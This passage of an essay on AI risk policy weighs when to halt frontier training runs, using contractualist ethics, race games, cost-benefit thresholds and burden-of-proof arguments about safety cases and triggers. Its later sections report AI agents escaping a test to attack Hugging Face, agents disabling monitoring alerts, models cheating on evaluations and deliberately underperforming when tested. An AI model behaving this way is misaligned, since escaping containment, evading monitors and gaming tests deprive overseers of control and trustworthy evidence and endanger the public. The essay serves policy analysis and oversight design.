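| Each person's chance of dying | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
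| Average number of deaths | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that anyone dies | Almost 100% | 0.01% |
| Most likely result | About 1,000 deaths | No deaths |

On a simple ex ante view, the medicine and the training run are equally acceptable, because each person faces the same risk for the same benefit. On the ex post view they differ, because the medicine will almost certainly kill somebody, who will have a very strong objection to it, while the training run will probably hurt nobody, in which case nobody will have an objection.

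If contractualists judge the run by its actual result, it is permissible when it goes well and wrong when it goes badly. *Can Contractualism Be Saved?* describes this dependence on consequences as a paradox of Scanlon's original view. An official who has to decide before the run starts also can't use such a view. Contractualists could instead discount each objection by the chance that anyone will be in a position to make it, but then the medicine would look about 10,000 times worse than a run that could wipe out the country, which seems backwards.

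The ex ante view avoids that result, and it can also explain why a correlated risk, one that would strike everyone at once, is worse than the table suggests. Scanlon allows people to object for reasons other than their own wellbeing. Most people would prefer a risk of only their own death to an equal risk that their children and friends would die too and everything they had worked for would be lost. Doctors could also withdraw the medicine after early deaths, whereas the training run might give no warning.

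Scanlon's test also applies to general principles, so people have to consider every run that a principle would permit. A hundred such runs would give each person about a 1% chance of dying, and a thousand would raise it to nearly 10%. Someone who would accept one run could reasonably reject a principle that allowed a thousand.

People who expect no benefit from a risky activity have an even better objection to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who wants nothing from air travel but lives under a flight path and dies when debris falls on him. Contractualists can reply that Jeb benefits from living in a society where people are free to pursue their own goals, even when this puts others at small risk. That reply works for most AI products but works badly for a possible catastrophe, because a society can halt a few enormous training runs and still leave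 people free to live as they choose.

The ex ante view can also be too generous to developers. In an example by Sophia Reibetanz, a hundred people work in a field with one unexploded mine, which will injure one of them. Z can disarm it, but doing so will give Z pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. Each worker has only a 1% chance of injury, so Z's certain illness outweighs any single worker's risk, and the view allows Z to leave the mine. Similarly, a company owner's certain loss might outweigh each citizen's tiny risk of death, however many citizens shared that risk. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has to give some weight to the number of people at risk, which Scanlon was trying to avoid.

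Some contractualists combine the two views because of cases like Frances Kamm's ambulance example. Many people would let ambulances speed to hospital, even though this will kill a few pedestrians, but they wouldn't forbid a driver to brake for a pedestrian in the road. By the same reasoning, people could accept a general policy of permitting training runs and still insist on stopping one if its tests pointed to a disaster.

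*Can Contractualism Be Saved?* argues that ex ante contractualism works only in a few stylised cases that rarely arise in practice. The training run above is stylised, since its risk is given as an exact number.

### Two developers in a race

The public's reasons to want restraint don't automatically give developers a reason to accept it. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to restrain their training or race. Each pair in the table lists A's payoff first, then B's. The figures are invented, and higher is better.

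| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B holds back, developer A gets 5 by racing and only 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. B faces the same payoffs, so each developer does better by racing whatever the other does. They both race and get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back doesn't solve it, because each developer would do better by breaking the promise.

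But both developers would have a selfish reason to accept an enforcer. A penalty of more than 2 for racing would make restraint the better choice whatever the other developer did. Each gains 2 when both show restraint, so each would give up as much as 2 to have enforcement. This is a small-scale version of Hobbes's argument for a sovereign. Gauthier hoped that rational people could manage without a sovereign by becoming disposed to cooperate with others who had the same disposition. That is difficult for companies, which can replace their leaders and hide their training runs.

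If the payoff for racing alone falls from 5 to 2, a developer prefers to restrain when the other restrains (3 rather than 2), but still prefers to race when the other races (1 rather than 0). The payoff might fall because the leader fears losing control of its own model, or because customers avoid a company that races while its rival restrains. This is an assurance game, in which each side wants to restrain but needs enough confidence that the other will. If $q$ is the probability that B restrains, A expects $3q$ from restraint and $2q + (1-q)$ from racing, so A should restrain when $q$ is greater than one half.

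The remedy depends on which game the developers are playing. Inspections that show each developer what the other is doing might be enough in the assurance game. In the prisoner's dilemma, knowing that a rival has stopped only makes racing more tempting, so the developers also need penalties. (Proposals for joint pauses often combine the two.)

Self-interest won't always produce an agreement, even with a reliable enforcer. If A has a large lead and expects 4 from an open race, it will refuse a deal that gives it 3. A might accept if B paid it or if the rules preserved its lead, but then A would again be profiting from its power to endanger others.

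Agreement gets harder as the number of developers grows. Nozick considers a case in which many people each do something too safe to frighten anyone, but their acts together are dangerous. They could share out a limited number of permits, but each would prefer to stay outside the scheme while everyone else held back. He thinks that without a government, nobody would be entitled to choose who may continue.

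### People missing from the bargain

The payoff table leaves out the public. If two developers each get a payoff of 3 from racing, they have no reason to stop, even if the race endangers millions of people. They might also agree on restraints that suit them and do little for anyone else, such as delaying releases to keep prices high while they continue dangerous internal work.

Hobbesian contractarians can include the public in the agreement because developers need customers, workers and legal protection. Countries that supply chips or offer large markets also have something to bargain with. A poor country with neither may have almost no influence, though a catastrophe could still harm it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar objection that contractarianism in general could exclude severely disabled people and the global poor if they can't contribute to cooperation or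 disrupt it.

Future people can't bargain with people alive today, because they have no way to help or threaten them. Scanlon's test handles this better, because someone who builds a power plant that will leak radiation in a century can still ask whether its future victims could reasonably object.

Human extinction is harder for Scanlon's contractualism to address, because it would leave no future people to object. People alive now could object to being killed, so contractualists have a reason to forbid a training run that threatens everyone. But that reason doesn't cover the loss of all later generations. Anyone who thinks this loss is the worst part of extinction needs a moral theory that goes beyond the objections individuals could make on their own behalf.

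### Consent that nobody gave

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement isn't an agreement. People who would have accepted a training run under ideal conditions haven't accepted it, just as someone who would have sold a house last year hasn't sold it. Even an actual agreement in the past wouldn't help much because, as David Hume pointed out, people aren't bound by what their ancestors consented to.

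Gauthier's defenders reply that the imaginary contract is a thought experiment for finding out what people have reason to do and doesn't bind anyone directly. If a rule would leave some people facing a serious danger for no benefit, they would probably refuse it, which shows that the rule is faulty. Gauthier's own standard, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, is that duties should be "truly endorsed in each individual's reason".

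This reply is convincing, but it limits what both sides can claim. A developer can use the thought experiment to argue that its run is reasonable, but can't treat the result as the public's permission. Likewise, proving that rational developers would accept a halt doesn't give anyone the authority to order one. That authority has to come from an actual law, contract or company rule.

Actual consent, when people can give it, is also better evidence than hypothetical consent. Nozick says the best way to find out what price two people would have agreed on is to let them negotiate. Eight billion people can't negotiate with a developer over a training run, but companies can sign agreements with one another and voters can elect legislators to set limits. If a legislature has considered a risk and forbidden it, a developer can't overrule that decision by arguing that rational citizens would have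 accepted it.

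## How much risk justifies intervention

A legislature that wants to set limits on training runs has to decide how much risk is enough to stop one. Few people would halt a run over a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, and few would allow a run that was more likely than not to kill everyone. Economists look for the cut-off by comparing what a halt costs with what it prevents. (This comparison leaves out whether outsiders have agreed to bear the risk, which may be a reason to stop a run even when its benefits are larger on average.)

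### The cost of a halt and the risk it removes

Let $C$ be the cost of a halt, including any benefits that arrive late because of it. Let $L$ be the loss if a disaster happens, in the same units, and let $\Delta p$ be the amount by which the halt lowers the probability of that disaster. On average the halt prevents a loss of $\Delta p \times L$, so it is worth its cost if

$$\Delta p > \frac{C}{L}$$

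*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) provides a figure for $L$. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they make safety policy. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a six-month halt would cost each American $1,000. $C/L$ is then $1,000 divided by $10 million, or one in 10,000. The halt would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of everyone dying from 5% to anything below 4.99%.

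Whether a halt is justified depends on how much it would reduce the risk, and that reduction can be small even when the risk is large. A halt that left a 20% risk unchanged would have no benefit, while in this example the benefit of one that eliminated a 0.1% risk would be ten times the loss it caused.

Jones asks how much to spend on making AI safer. In his main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction over ten years, and spending can remove up to half of that risk. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP, even if future generations are given no weight. If the risk is only 0.5%, the figure falls to 8.3%. Both figures depend on his guess that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk.

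### Acting under doubt

Officials usually have to decide before anyone knows whether a run is dangerous. Let $q$ be an official's credence, or degree of belief, that it is. Let $W$ be the cost of a wrongful halt and $M$ the cost of a missed halt. Halting has an expected cost of $(1-q)W$, and letting the run continue has an expected cost of $qM$. The official should therefore halt the run when

$$q > \frac{W}{W+M}$$

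| Cost of a wrongful halt : cost of a missed halt | Halt when the credence in danger exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 : 99 | 1% |
| 1 : 1 | 50% |
| 3 : 1 | 75% |
| 19 : 1 | 95% |

This agrees with the $C/L$ rule. If a halt costs 1 and would certainly prevent a loss of 100, failing to halt leaves society 99 worse off, because it suffers the loss but avoids the cost of the halt. A needless halt leaves society 1 worse off, so the ratio is 1 to 99, and the 1% threshold equals $C/L$.

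The table shows that a strong presumption against interference, such as requiring 75% confidence before a halt, implies that a wrongful halt is three times as bad as a missed one. That is believable for a chatbot that sometimes gives poor advice, since a ban would deprive millions of people of a useful product to prevent harm that the developer could correct. It is very hard to believe when the choice is between a three-month delay and a possible catastrophe. Even the 50% standard that liberal arguments support for a short pause looks too high in that case, because it implies that the two mistakes are equally bad. The threshold would rise again for a permanent ban on a whole industry, because a wrongful halt would then be much worse.

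Defenders of a strong presumption can also distrust the official's credence. If officials who report a 10% chance of danger turn out to be right only 1% of the time, the law should require a higher reported figure than the formula gives. But officials who hope for tax revenue or military advantage may report too little danger, in which case the law should require a lower one.

### The value of waiting

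A run that looks worthwhile today may still be worth delaying. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can favour irreversible projects too much. Delaying a dam, for example, lets people act on what they learn about the valley's worth while they can still decide not to flood it. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its option value.

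Suppose a training run will bring benefits worth 10 if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it is dangerous, with a 5% chance that it is dangerous. Starting now is worth $0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 100 = 4.5$ on average, so it is better than never starting. Suppose also that waiting six months would cut the benefits to 9 but reveal for certain whether the run is dangerous. The developer would cancel a dangerous run and proceed with a safe one, so waiting is worth $0.95 \times 9 = 8.55$ on average.

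The advantage of waiting comes entirely from what the developer learns. If the developer waits six months, learns nothing and then goes ahead, the result is worth only 3.55. In this example, waiting is still the better choice even if the tests catch only about a fifth of dangerous runs, as long as they don't flag safe ones as dangerous.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) cites a similar result by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that it can be better to adopt a transformative technology later if its harms are partly irreversible. The usual reply is that delay causes irreversible losses too. A patient who dies during a six-month pause can't benefit from a cure that arrives afterwards. This is a good objection to treating a halt as harmless, but extinction would be a larger loss because it would leave nobody to change course, as people still could after a harmful delay.

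### Jones on growth and extinction

In a 2023 paper, Jones asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. He supposes that AI raises growth in consumption from 2% to 10% a year, and that adopting it carries a one-off chance of killing everyone. The largest risk worth taking depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with $\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, but when it is 2 or more, wellbeing has an upper limit, however much people consume.

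| $\gamma$ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth, and death rates halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At the higher values of $\gamma$, even infinite wealth doesn't justify much risk, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more consumption and lose everything if they die. The value of a longer life doesn't level off in this way. Halving the death rate in Jones's model doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and people would accept roughly a one-in-four chance of extinction to get it. The case for taking large risks with AI therefore depends much more on medical advances than on greater wealth.

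These results are also very sensitive to the size of the risk. In a simpler version of the model, the danger accumulates for as long as people use the AI. With $\gamma$ at 1 and an extinction risk of 1% a year, the best policy is to use the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the chance of extinction has reached one in three. At 2% a year, the best policy is to shut it down immediately. Jones admits he made up both figures, and nobody today could measure the risk precisely enough to tell them apart.

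Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people disagree, and that their view could mean lower risk cut-offs. He also says it may be best to delay AI until safety work has lowered the risk. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, added pauses to Jones's model. After correcting a coding error in 2025, Houlden reported that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

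### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, long known for his warnings about human extinction, takes the medical argument much further. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the creation of AI far more capable than humans to risky surgery for a fatal disease. He counts only people who are alive now, and he assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If the launch goes well, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If $x$ is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it increases life expectancy when

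$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

This holds for any $x$ below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years of life, the cut-off falls to 33%.

Those figures compare launching now with never launching, but people could also wait while safety research continues. If that research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the best wait at about eight months when the risk starts at 20%, 9.4 years when it starts at 50%, and zero when it starts at 5%. Another version of the model assumes that people are reluctant to gamble with their lives, that they discount the future by 3% a year, and that life after the launch is twice as good. The best wait for the 20% case is then 1.1 years, and the launch still has a 17.9% chance of killing everyone.

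One of Bostrom's simplifications makes waiting look deadlier than it is. He turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. But he also reports that 170,000 people die each day, which is only about 0.76% of the world's population a year. With that lower rate in his formula, the eight-month wait becomes one of about eleven years. (The right answer is probably somewhat shorter, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.)

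In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects to Bostrom's whole approach, complaining that it leaves out future generations and ignores what people actually want. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000, although he cites no survey. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. Bostrom acknowledges that he considers only existing people, and he denies that his calculations alone support any particular policy. They do show that a high risk of extinction doesn't automatically rule out building superintelligence for someone who cares only about the length of their own life.

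### What survives of the precautionary principle

Jones and Bostrom both count the benefits people lose during a halt. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, has argued since the early 2000s that strict versions of the precautionary principle overlook such losses. A rule against anything that might cause serious harm would forbid a dangerous training run. But halting the run might also cause serious harm, perhaps by delaying a vaccine, so the rule would forbid the halt too. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and neglect others.

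Weaker versions avoid this contradiction. According to Winter and Bullock, the European Union's version requires officials to consider the downsides of both regulating and failing to regulate. That is sensible, though close to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

Sunstein accepts a narrower kind of precaution against catastrophe. When officials can't put meaningful probabilities on the outcomes, they may sometimes choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst result of a short halt is some lost income and a late product, this rule favours the halt over a run that might kill everyone. The rule doesn't clearly favour either option if the halt might let a reckless government build the same system first, because both could then end in the same disaster.

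### Tiny probabilities and divided experts

As $L$ grows, $C/L$ shrinks, and an infinite loss would justify any halt that reduced its probability at all. Some scholars use this argument to defend precaution against extinction. Winter and Bullock accept the logic in theory but doubt that the possible losses from AI are "more infinite" than the possible benefits. If a halt had a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing an extinction that AI would have prevented, the same argument would forbid the halt.

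Very large finite numbers cause similar trouble. Haggstrom recalls Bostrom's 2013 claim that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Haggstrom was uneasy at the thought of politicians taking this literally. They would have good reason not to, because nobody could tell whether a halt had changed the risk by so small an amount, or even whether it had raised or lowered it. Officials should want evidence that a halt lowers the risk by an amount they can estimate at least roughly.

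Supporters of intervention don't need such tiny numbers. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They add that democratic governments can't base policy on the argument from future generations, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

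Published estimates of the risk from AI are much larger than one in 100 million, but they vary widely. Jones's 2025 paper cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024. The median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the mean was above 10%. The respondents hadn't seen what the most capable models of 2026 can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence.

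Averaging doesn't remove the disagreement. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 91%, the median is 1% but the mean is 10%. An official who trusts all ten equally should use the mean, since a halt has to be worthwhile on average across the possibilities. An official who thinks the tenth expert has made a mistake can reasonably use a figure close to 1%. Under the 1-to-99 ratio, a 10% credence clearly justifies a halt, while 1% only reaches the threshold.

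Surveys of this kind also don't measure how much a particular halt would reduce the risk. Suppose the overall risk is 10%, and a six-month pause would remove a fiftieth of it, or 0.2 percentage points. That is twenty times the threshold in the $1,000 example. But if superintelligence would end almost all deaths, a six-month delay would mean about 31 million more deaths, or 0.38% of the world's population. The threshold is then 0.38%, and the pause isn't worthwhile. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of those deaths, the threshold drops to about 0.04% and the pause is worthwhile. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about a pause because they expect superintelligence to prevent different numbers of deaths.

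Even some supporters of slowing AI down would consider fairly large risks. Lifland and colleagues' example of a legal limit would require companies to keep existential risk below 1% a month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would have about an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe, more than twice what Jones's model allows for growth alone when $\gamma$ is 2.

### Whether a pause lowers the risk

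All these calculations assume that a halt makes people safer. Most obviously, it could give researchers time to find and fix dangerous behaviour. Bostrom expects this work to go fastest once they can study the finished system. In his scenarios, safety work then removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, compared with 5% or 10% a year beforehand. A pause of nearly four months would therefore remove about 30% of the risk if it began once the system was finished, and between 1.5% and 3% if it came earlier. He recommends moving quickly towards the most capable systems and pausing briefly before full deployment.

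These rates are assumptions. Bostrom prefers a late pause, but by then the dangerous model already exists, so someone could steal it or it could escape during testing. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from inside a test. A pause before training avoids those risks, though it gives researchers less to study. The benefit of a late pause also depends on whether evaluations can reveal that the model is dangerous.

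Better safety techniques might also lead developers to take more risks. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish developers should be willing to accept even more. Such a developer might respond to safer methods by launching sooner, which would offset some of the safety benefit.

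A pause could also lead to a sudden leap in capabilities when training resumes, if chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime. Society would then have had no chance to get used to the models in between. This is a stronger objection to a long pause with an abrupt end than to a short one. Lifland and colleagues would follow a temporary pause with limits on how companies use their computing power. One version would require companies to use at least 70% of it to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, with the code and results published. That leaves no more than 5% for everything else, so extra chips wouldn't automatically produce a leap.

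Rivals are a more serious problem for a company that pauses alone. Suppose its model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a pause would reduce this to 8%. A careless rival, whose model carries a 20% risk, might overtake it in the meantime. The pause lowers the overall risk to 9.2% if the chance of being overtaken is one in ten, but raises it to 11% if the chance is one in four. It reduces the risk only if that chance is below one in six. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead to work on safety, but he thinks any current lead is a few months at most.

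The same worry applies to countries. Winter and Bullock expect AI research to continue in authoritarian states if democracies restrict it. Lifland and colleagues answer that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American models and can steal American algorithms. This is plausible while Chinese companies are behind, but the effect would end once they no longer needed American models to make progress.

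Longer pauses can cause further problems. Researchers may move to companies or countries where the work continues, possibly with less attention to safety. Bostrom also worries that a pause could become permanent by default, or that an early one could seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later. These problems seem manageable if the delay lasts weeks or months and developers have specific safety work to finish in that time. A ten-year halt would need much stronger evidence that it lowers the risk, because it would give researchers and rivals far more time to go elsewhere.

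## Who has to prove what, and whose evidence counts

Judging whether a pause would make a model safer requires evidence about that model, and the developer holds nearly all of it, from test results to logs of what the model did. The burden of proof therefore matters more for frontier AI than for most products. If critics have to prove that a model is dangerous, they must first get the evidence from the company they want to stop, whereas a company that has to prove its model is safe already has most of it.

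### Proving danger and proving safety

Suppose a developer is halfway through a reinforcement-learning run, and its tests leave open whether the model could break out of its training environment. If whoever wants to intervene has to show danger, events go roughly like this:

1. The run continues while a critic or an official looks into it.
2. The critic asks the developer for its records, and may need a court order to get them.
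3. The critic tries to convince a judge or regulator that the records meet the standard of proof.
4. The run stops if the critic succeeds. If the records are inconclusive, it carries on.

If the developer has to show safety, the order changes:

1. The run stops at a point that the rules fix in advance.
2. The developer states exactly what it claims, for example that the model can't reach the internet during the next stage, and sets out its evidence.
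3. A reviewer looks for gaps, and the developer tries to close them.
4. The run resumes if the reviewer is satisfied. If the evidence is inconclusive, it stays stopped.

Slow investigation hurts the critic under the first arrangement and the developer under the second. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers saw some of its agents' unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An outsider with fewer records could hardly have proved danger sooner. Under the second arrangement, nobody would have needed to prove it, because unexplained traffic undermines any claim that the agents are contained. That arrangement also leads to more wrongful halts, since a developer may have a safe model and no good way to show it.

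The usual document for the second arrangement is a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and trace them to safety-critical industries. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, list the arguments that developers typically use for frontier models:

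- **Inability:** the model isn't capable of the harm.
- **Control:** the model may be capable of the harm, but safeguards would prevent it.
- **Alignment:** the model is unlikely to attempt the harm.

The inability argument is the easiest to test, but developers lose the use of it as their models improve. OpenAI can no longer use it for cyberattacks by its Astra models, because it has determined that these models may have a critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training, so it depends heavily on isolating and monitoring the models. A safety case for such a training run is therefore mostly a control argument, and control failed in July. OpenAI has since cut frontier training off from the live internet. According to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security,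 no internet access*, METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit groups that study AI risk, nevertheless reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in October, three weeks after training had resumed.

OpenAI proposed safety cases in guidelines for reinforcement learning on 29 September 2026, but didn't promise to stop every run that lacked one. It called them "an aspirational north star", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three*, and doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines also didn't cover internal use or release. By 18 November the company had gone further, saying that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it advances to the next stage. Staff who want to proceed now have to make a case, which is a real change, although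 their own company judges whether they have made it.

### What can set off a review or a halt

Few people want a safety case for every small model, so rules need a trigger, meaning an event, measurement or finding that permits or requires a halt. The main candidates differ in when they work and how hard they are to check.

| Trigger | What it detects | What it misses | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
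| Training compute, the number of calculations used in training | Very large runs, before they start | Smaller models that better methods have made dangerous; what the large model can actually do | Low: the developer can work it out from its chips and schedule |
| Measured capability | Specific dangerous skills, such as breaking into computers | Skills that nobody tests for, or that the model doesn't show in the test | High: experts, computing power and often weeks of work |
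| Serious incident | A failure that has really happened | The first catastrophe, and near misses that fall outside the definition | Low to notice if the harm is obvious, high to investigate |
| Missing safeguard | A gap in protection, before anyone exploits it | Dangers that the safeguard wasn't designed for, and safeguards that exist but don't work | Moderate, and continuous |

Compute is the crudest of these measures, but it is the only one available before there is a model to examine. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers developers based on how much compute they use. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) gives the threshold as more than $10^{26}$ operations, with extra duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Such a rough measure works well for choosing which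 developers to inspect, but it would be a bad reason to keep a model off the market permanently.

Writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls for mandatory, "capability-based" national regulation, meaning rules based on what models can do. Capabilities indicate danger more directly, but somebody has to build a model before anyone can measure them, and the model may already be able to cause harm during the test.

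Incidents are the most persuasive evidence, but they arrive last, which is too late if the first one is a catastrophe. OpenAI's monitoring scheme illustrates, on a small scale, how a trigger for missing safeguards can reverse the burden of proof. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, so the critic doesn't have to prove anything. By comparison, IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* summarises a complaint that says the attack on Hugging Face went on for about two and a half days. The monitoring adds an estimated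 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, which is a substantial expense but a small one compared with the cost of halting the work.

These triggers work better in sequence than alone. Compute can be used to identify which runs are worth testing, and the test results can show which safeguards the developer needs. If a safeguard is missing, work stops until the developer supplies it. Incidents serve as a check on how well the first three triggers worked.

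### When the company decides whether it has crossed the line

A trigger is self-judging when the rule names a threshold and the regulated company decides whether it has crossed that threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, works this way. If a model under development reaches a "Critical" capability, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before release. An internal group of company leaders recommends which safeguards are enough, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

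There is a reasonable argument for letting a company judge its own model. The company knows the model best, can act within hours and doesn't have to give dangerous details to outsiders. It doesn't always judge in its own favour either. OpenAI's finding about Astra, for example, led to stricter and more expensive controls on its own research. But the company has a stake in the result. If it admits to crossing a threshold, it may lose months to a rival, while if it interprets the same ambiguous results more optimistically, it loses nothing in the short term.

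Vague thresholds make it easier to read the evidence optimistically. Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries like aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and no company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause, and often it wasn't clear who had the final decision or a veto. Several measured their risk against that of competitors, so they could all become more dangerous together without any of them crossing a threshold. The study scored written promises rather than conduct, so a careful company could score poorly, but outsiders can hold a company only to what it wrote.

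SB 53 gives these documents some legal force. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. This gives developers a reason to promise less, because violations are harder to show when a framework commits them to little.

### Whose knowledge the law accepts

Oren Perez's *The Law of Stop* distinguishes the evidence that justifies a stop from "epistemic standing", his term for whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting one. Arguments about triggers usually treat these as one question. Anyone can see that a passenger is caught in an escalator, so the law lets anyone press the red button. Shutting down a chemical plant takes trained operators, because an abrupt shutdown can release the substance they are trying to contain. With AI agents, several parties each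 hold part of the knowledge. The developer knows how it trained the model, a cloud company sees the traffic, and the victim may notice the attack first, as Hugging Face did.

Perez finds that current law mostly leaves this open. The European Union's AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to suspend it when the organisation has "reason to consider" that it poses certain risks, which gives the organisation's judgment some standing. But the Act doesn't specify who else may order a suspension, what evidence it must rest on, or when the system may start again.

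In the June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models, too, no rule settled whether the US government's evidence was enough or whose assessment prevailed. The government pointed to a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic answered that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. Without such a rule, both sides could have been right about every fact and still disagreed.

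Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators enforceable access to the evidence on which a stop depends. Defenders of a presumption against interference should want this as much as its critics do, because a duty to prove danger is fair only if whoever bears it can see the evidence. Without that access, a developer can avoid a stop by withholding its records.

### How far to trust the tests

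Access helps only if the evidence is reliable, and tests of frontier models have become less reliable in several ways. The simplest problem is that when a model completes nearly every task in a set, the test gives only a lower bound on its ability. A capability threshold above the range of the test is then useless until someone builds harder tasks.

Cheating also makes test results harder to interpret. Perez cites a July 2026 report in which the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat and none reliably acknowledged it. Testers may overrate a model's skill if they count a cheated task as a success, or underrate it if they count the task as a failure, since the model might have managed it honestly. The same results can therefore put a model above or below a threshold. Cheating can also be dangerous in itself. METR and Redwood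 concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's automated scorer worked.

Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if dangerous models can recognise the test. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of models are dangerous, that a safe model passes 95% of the time, and that a dangerous one passes 20% of the time when it can't tell it is being tested. A pass then cuts the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 2%. If the dangerous model can recognise the test and behaves well, so that it passes 90% of the time, a pass cuts the chance only to about 9.5%, which hardly justifies running the test. Perez cites experiments showing that models can deliberately underperform in evaluations, and OpenAI's September guidelines advise developers to track whether models notice that they are being tested and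 to set levels that block further progress.

Developers can also watch what a model does outside formal tests. This works best when the model writes out its reasoning, because a monitor can then read a plan to cheat before the model carries it out. But monitors can fail. California's attorney general says in a lawsuit against OpenAI that the company reported finding internal agents that could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

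Human investigators struggle with the volume of material. The three outside researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

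Poor tests leave more cases undecided, and whoever bears the burden of proof loses those cases. Under the cost-ratio rule, this favours putting the burden on the developer where a missed halt could be catastrophic and a wrongful one would delay work by a few weeks. Bearing the burden also gives developers a reason to pay for better tests, which they lack when they benefit from uncertainty.

### Evaluators inside the company

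An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with employee-like access inside a developer. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving third-party evaluators such access permanently, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the same commitment. An evaluator who can read training records and talk to staff is much harder to mislead than one who receives a finished model a week before release.

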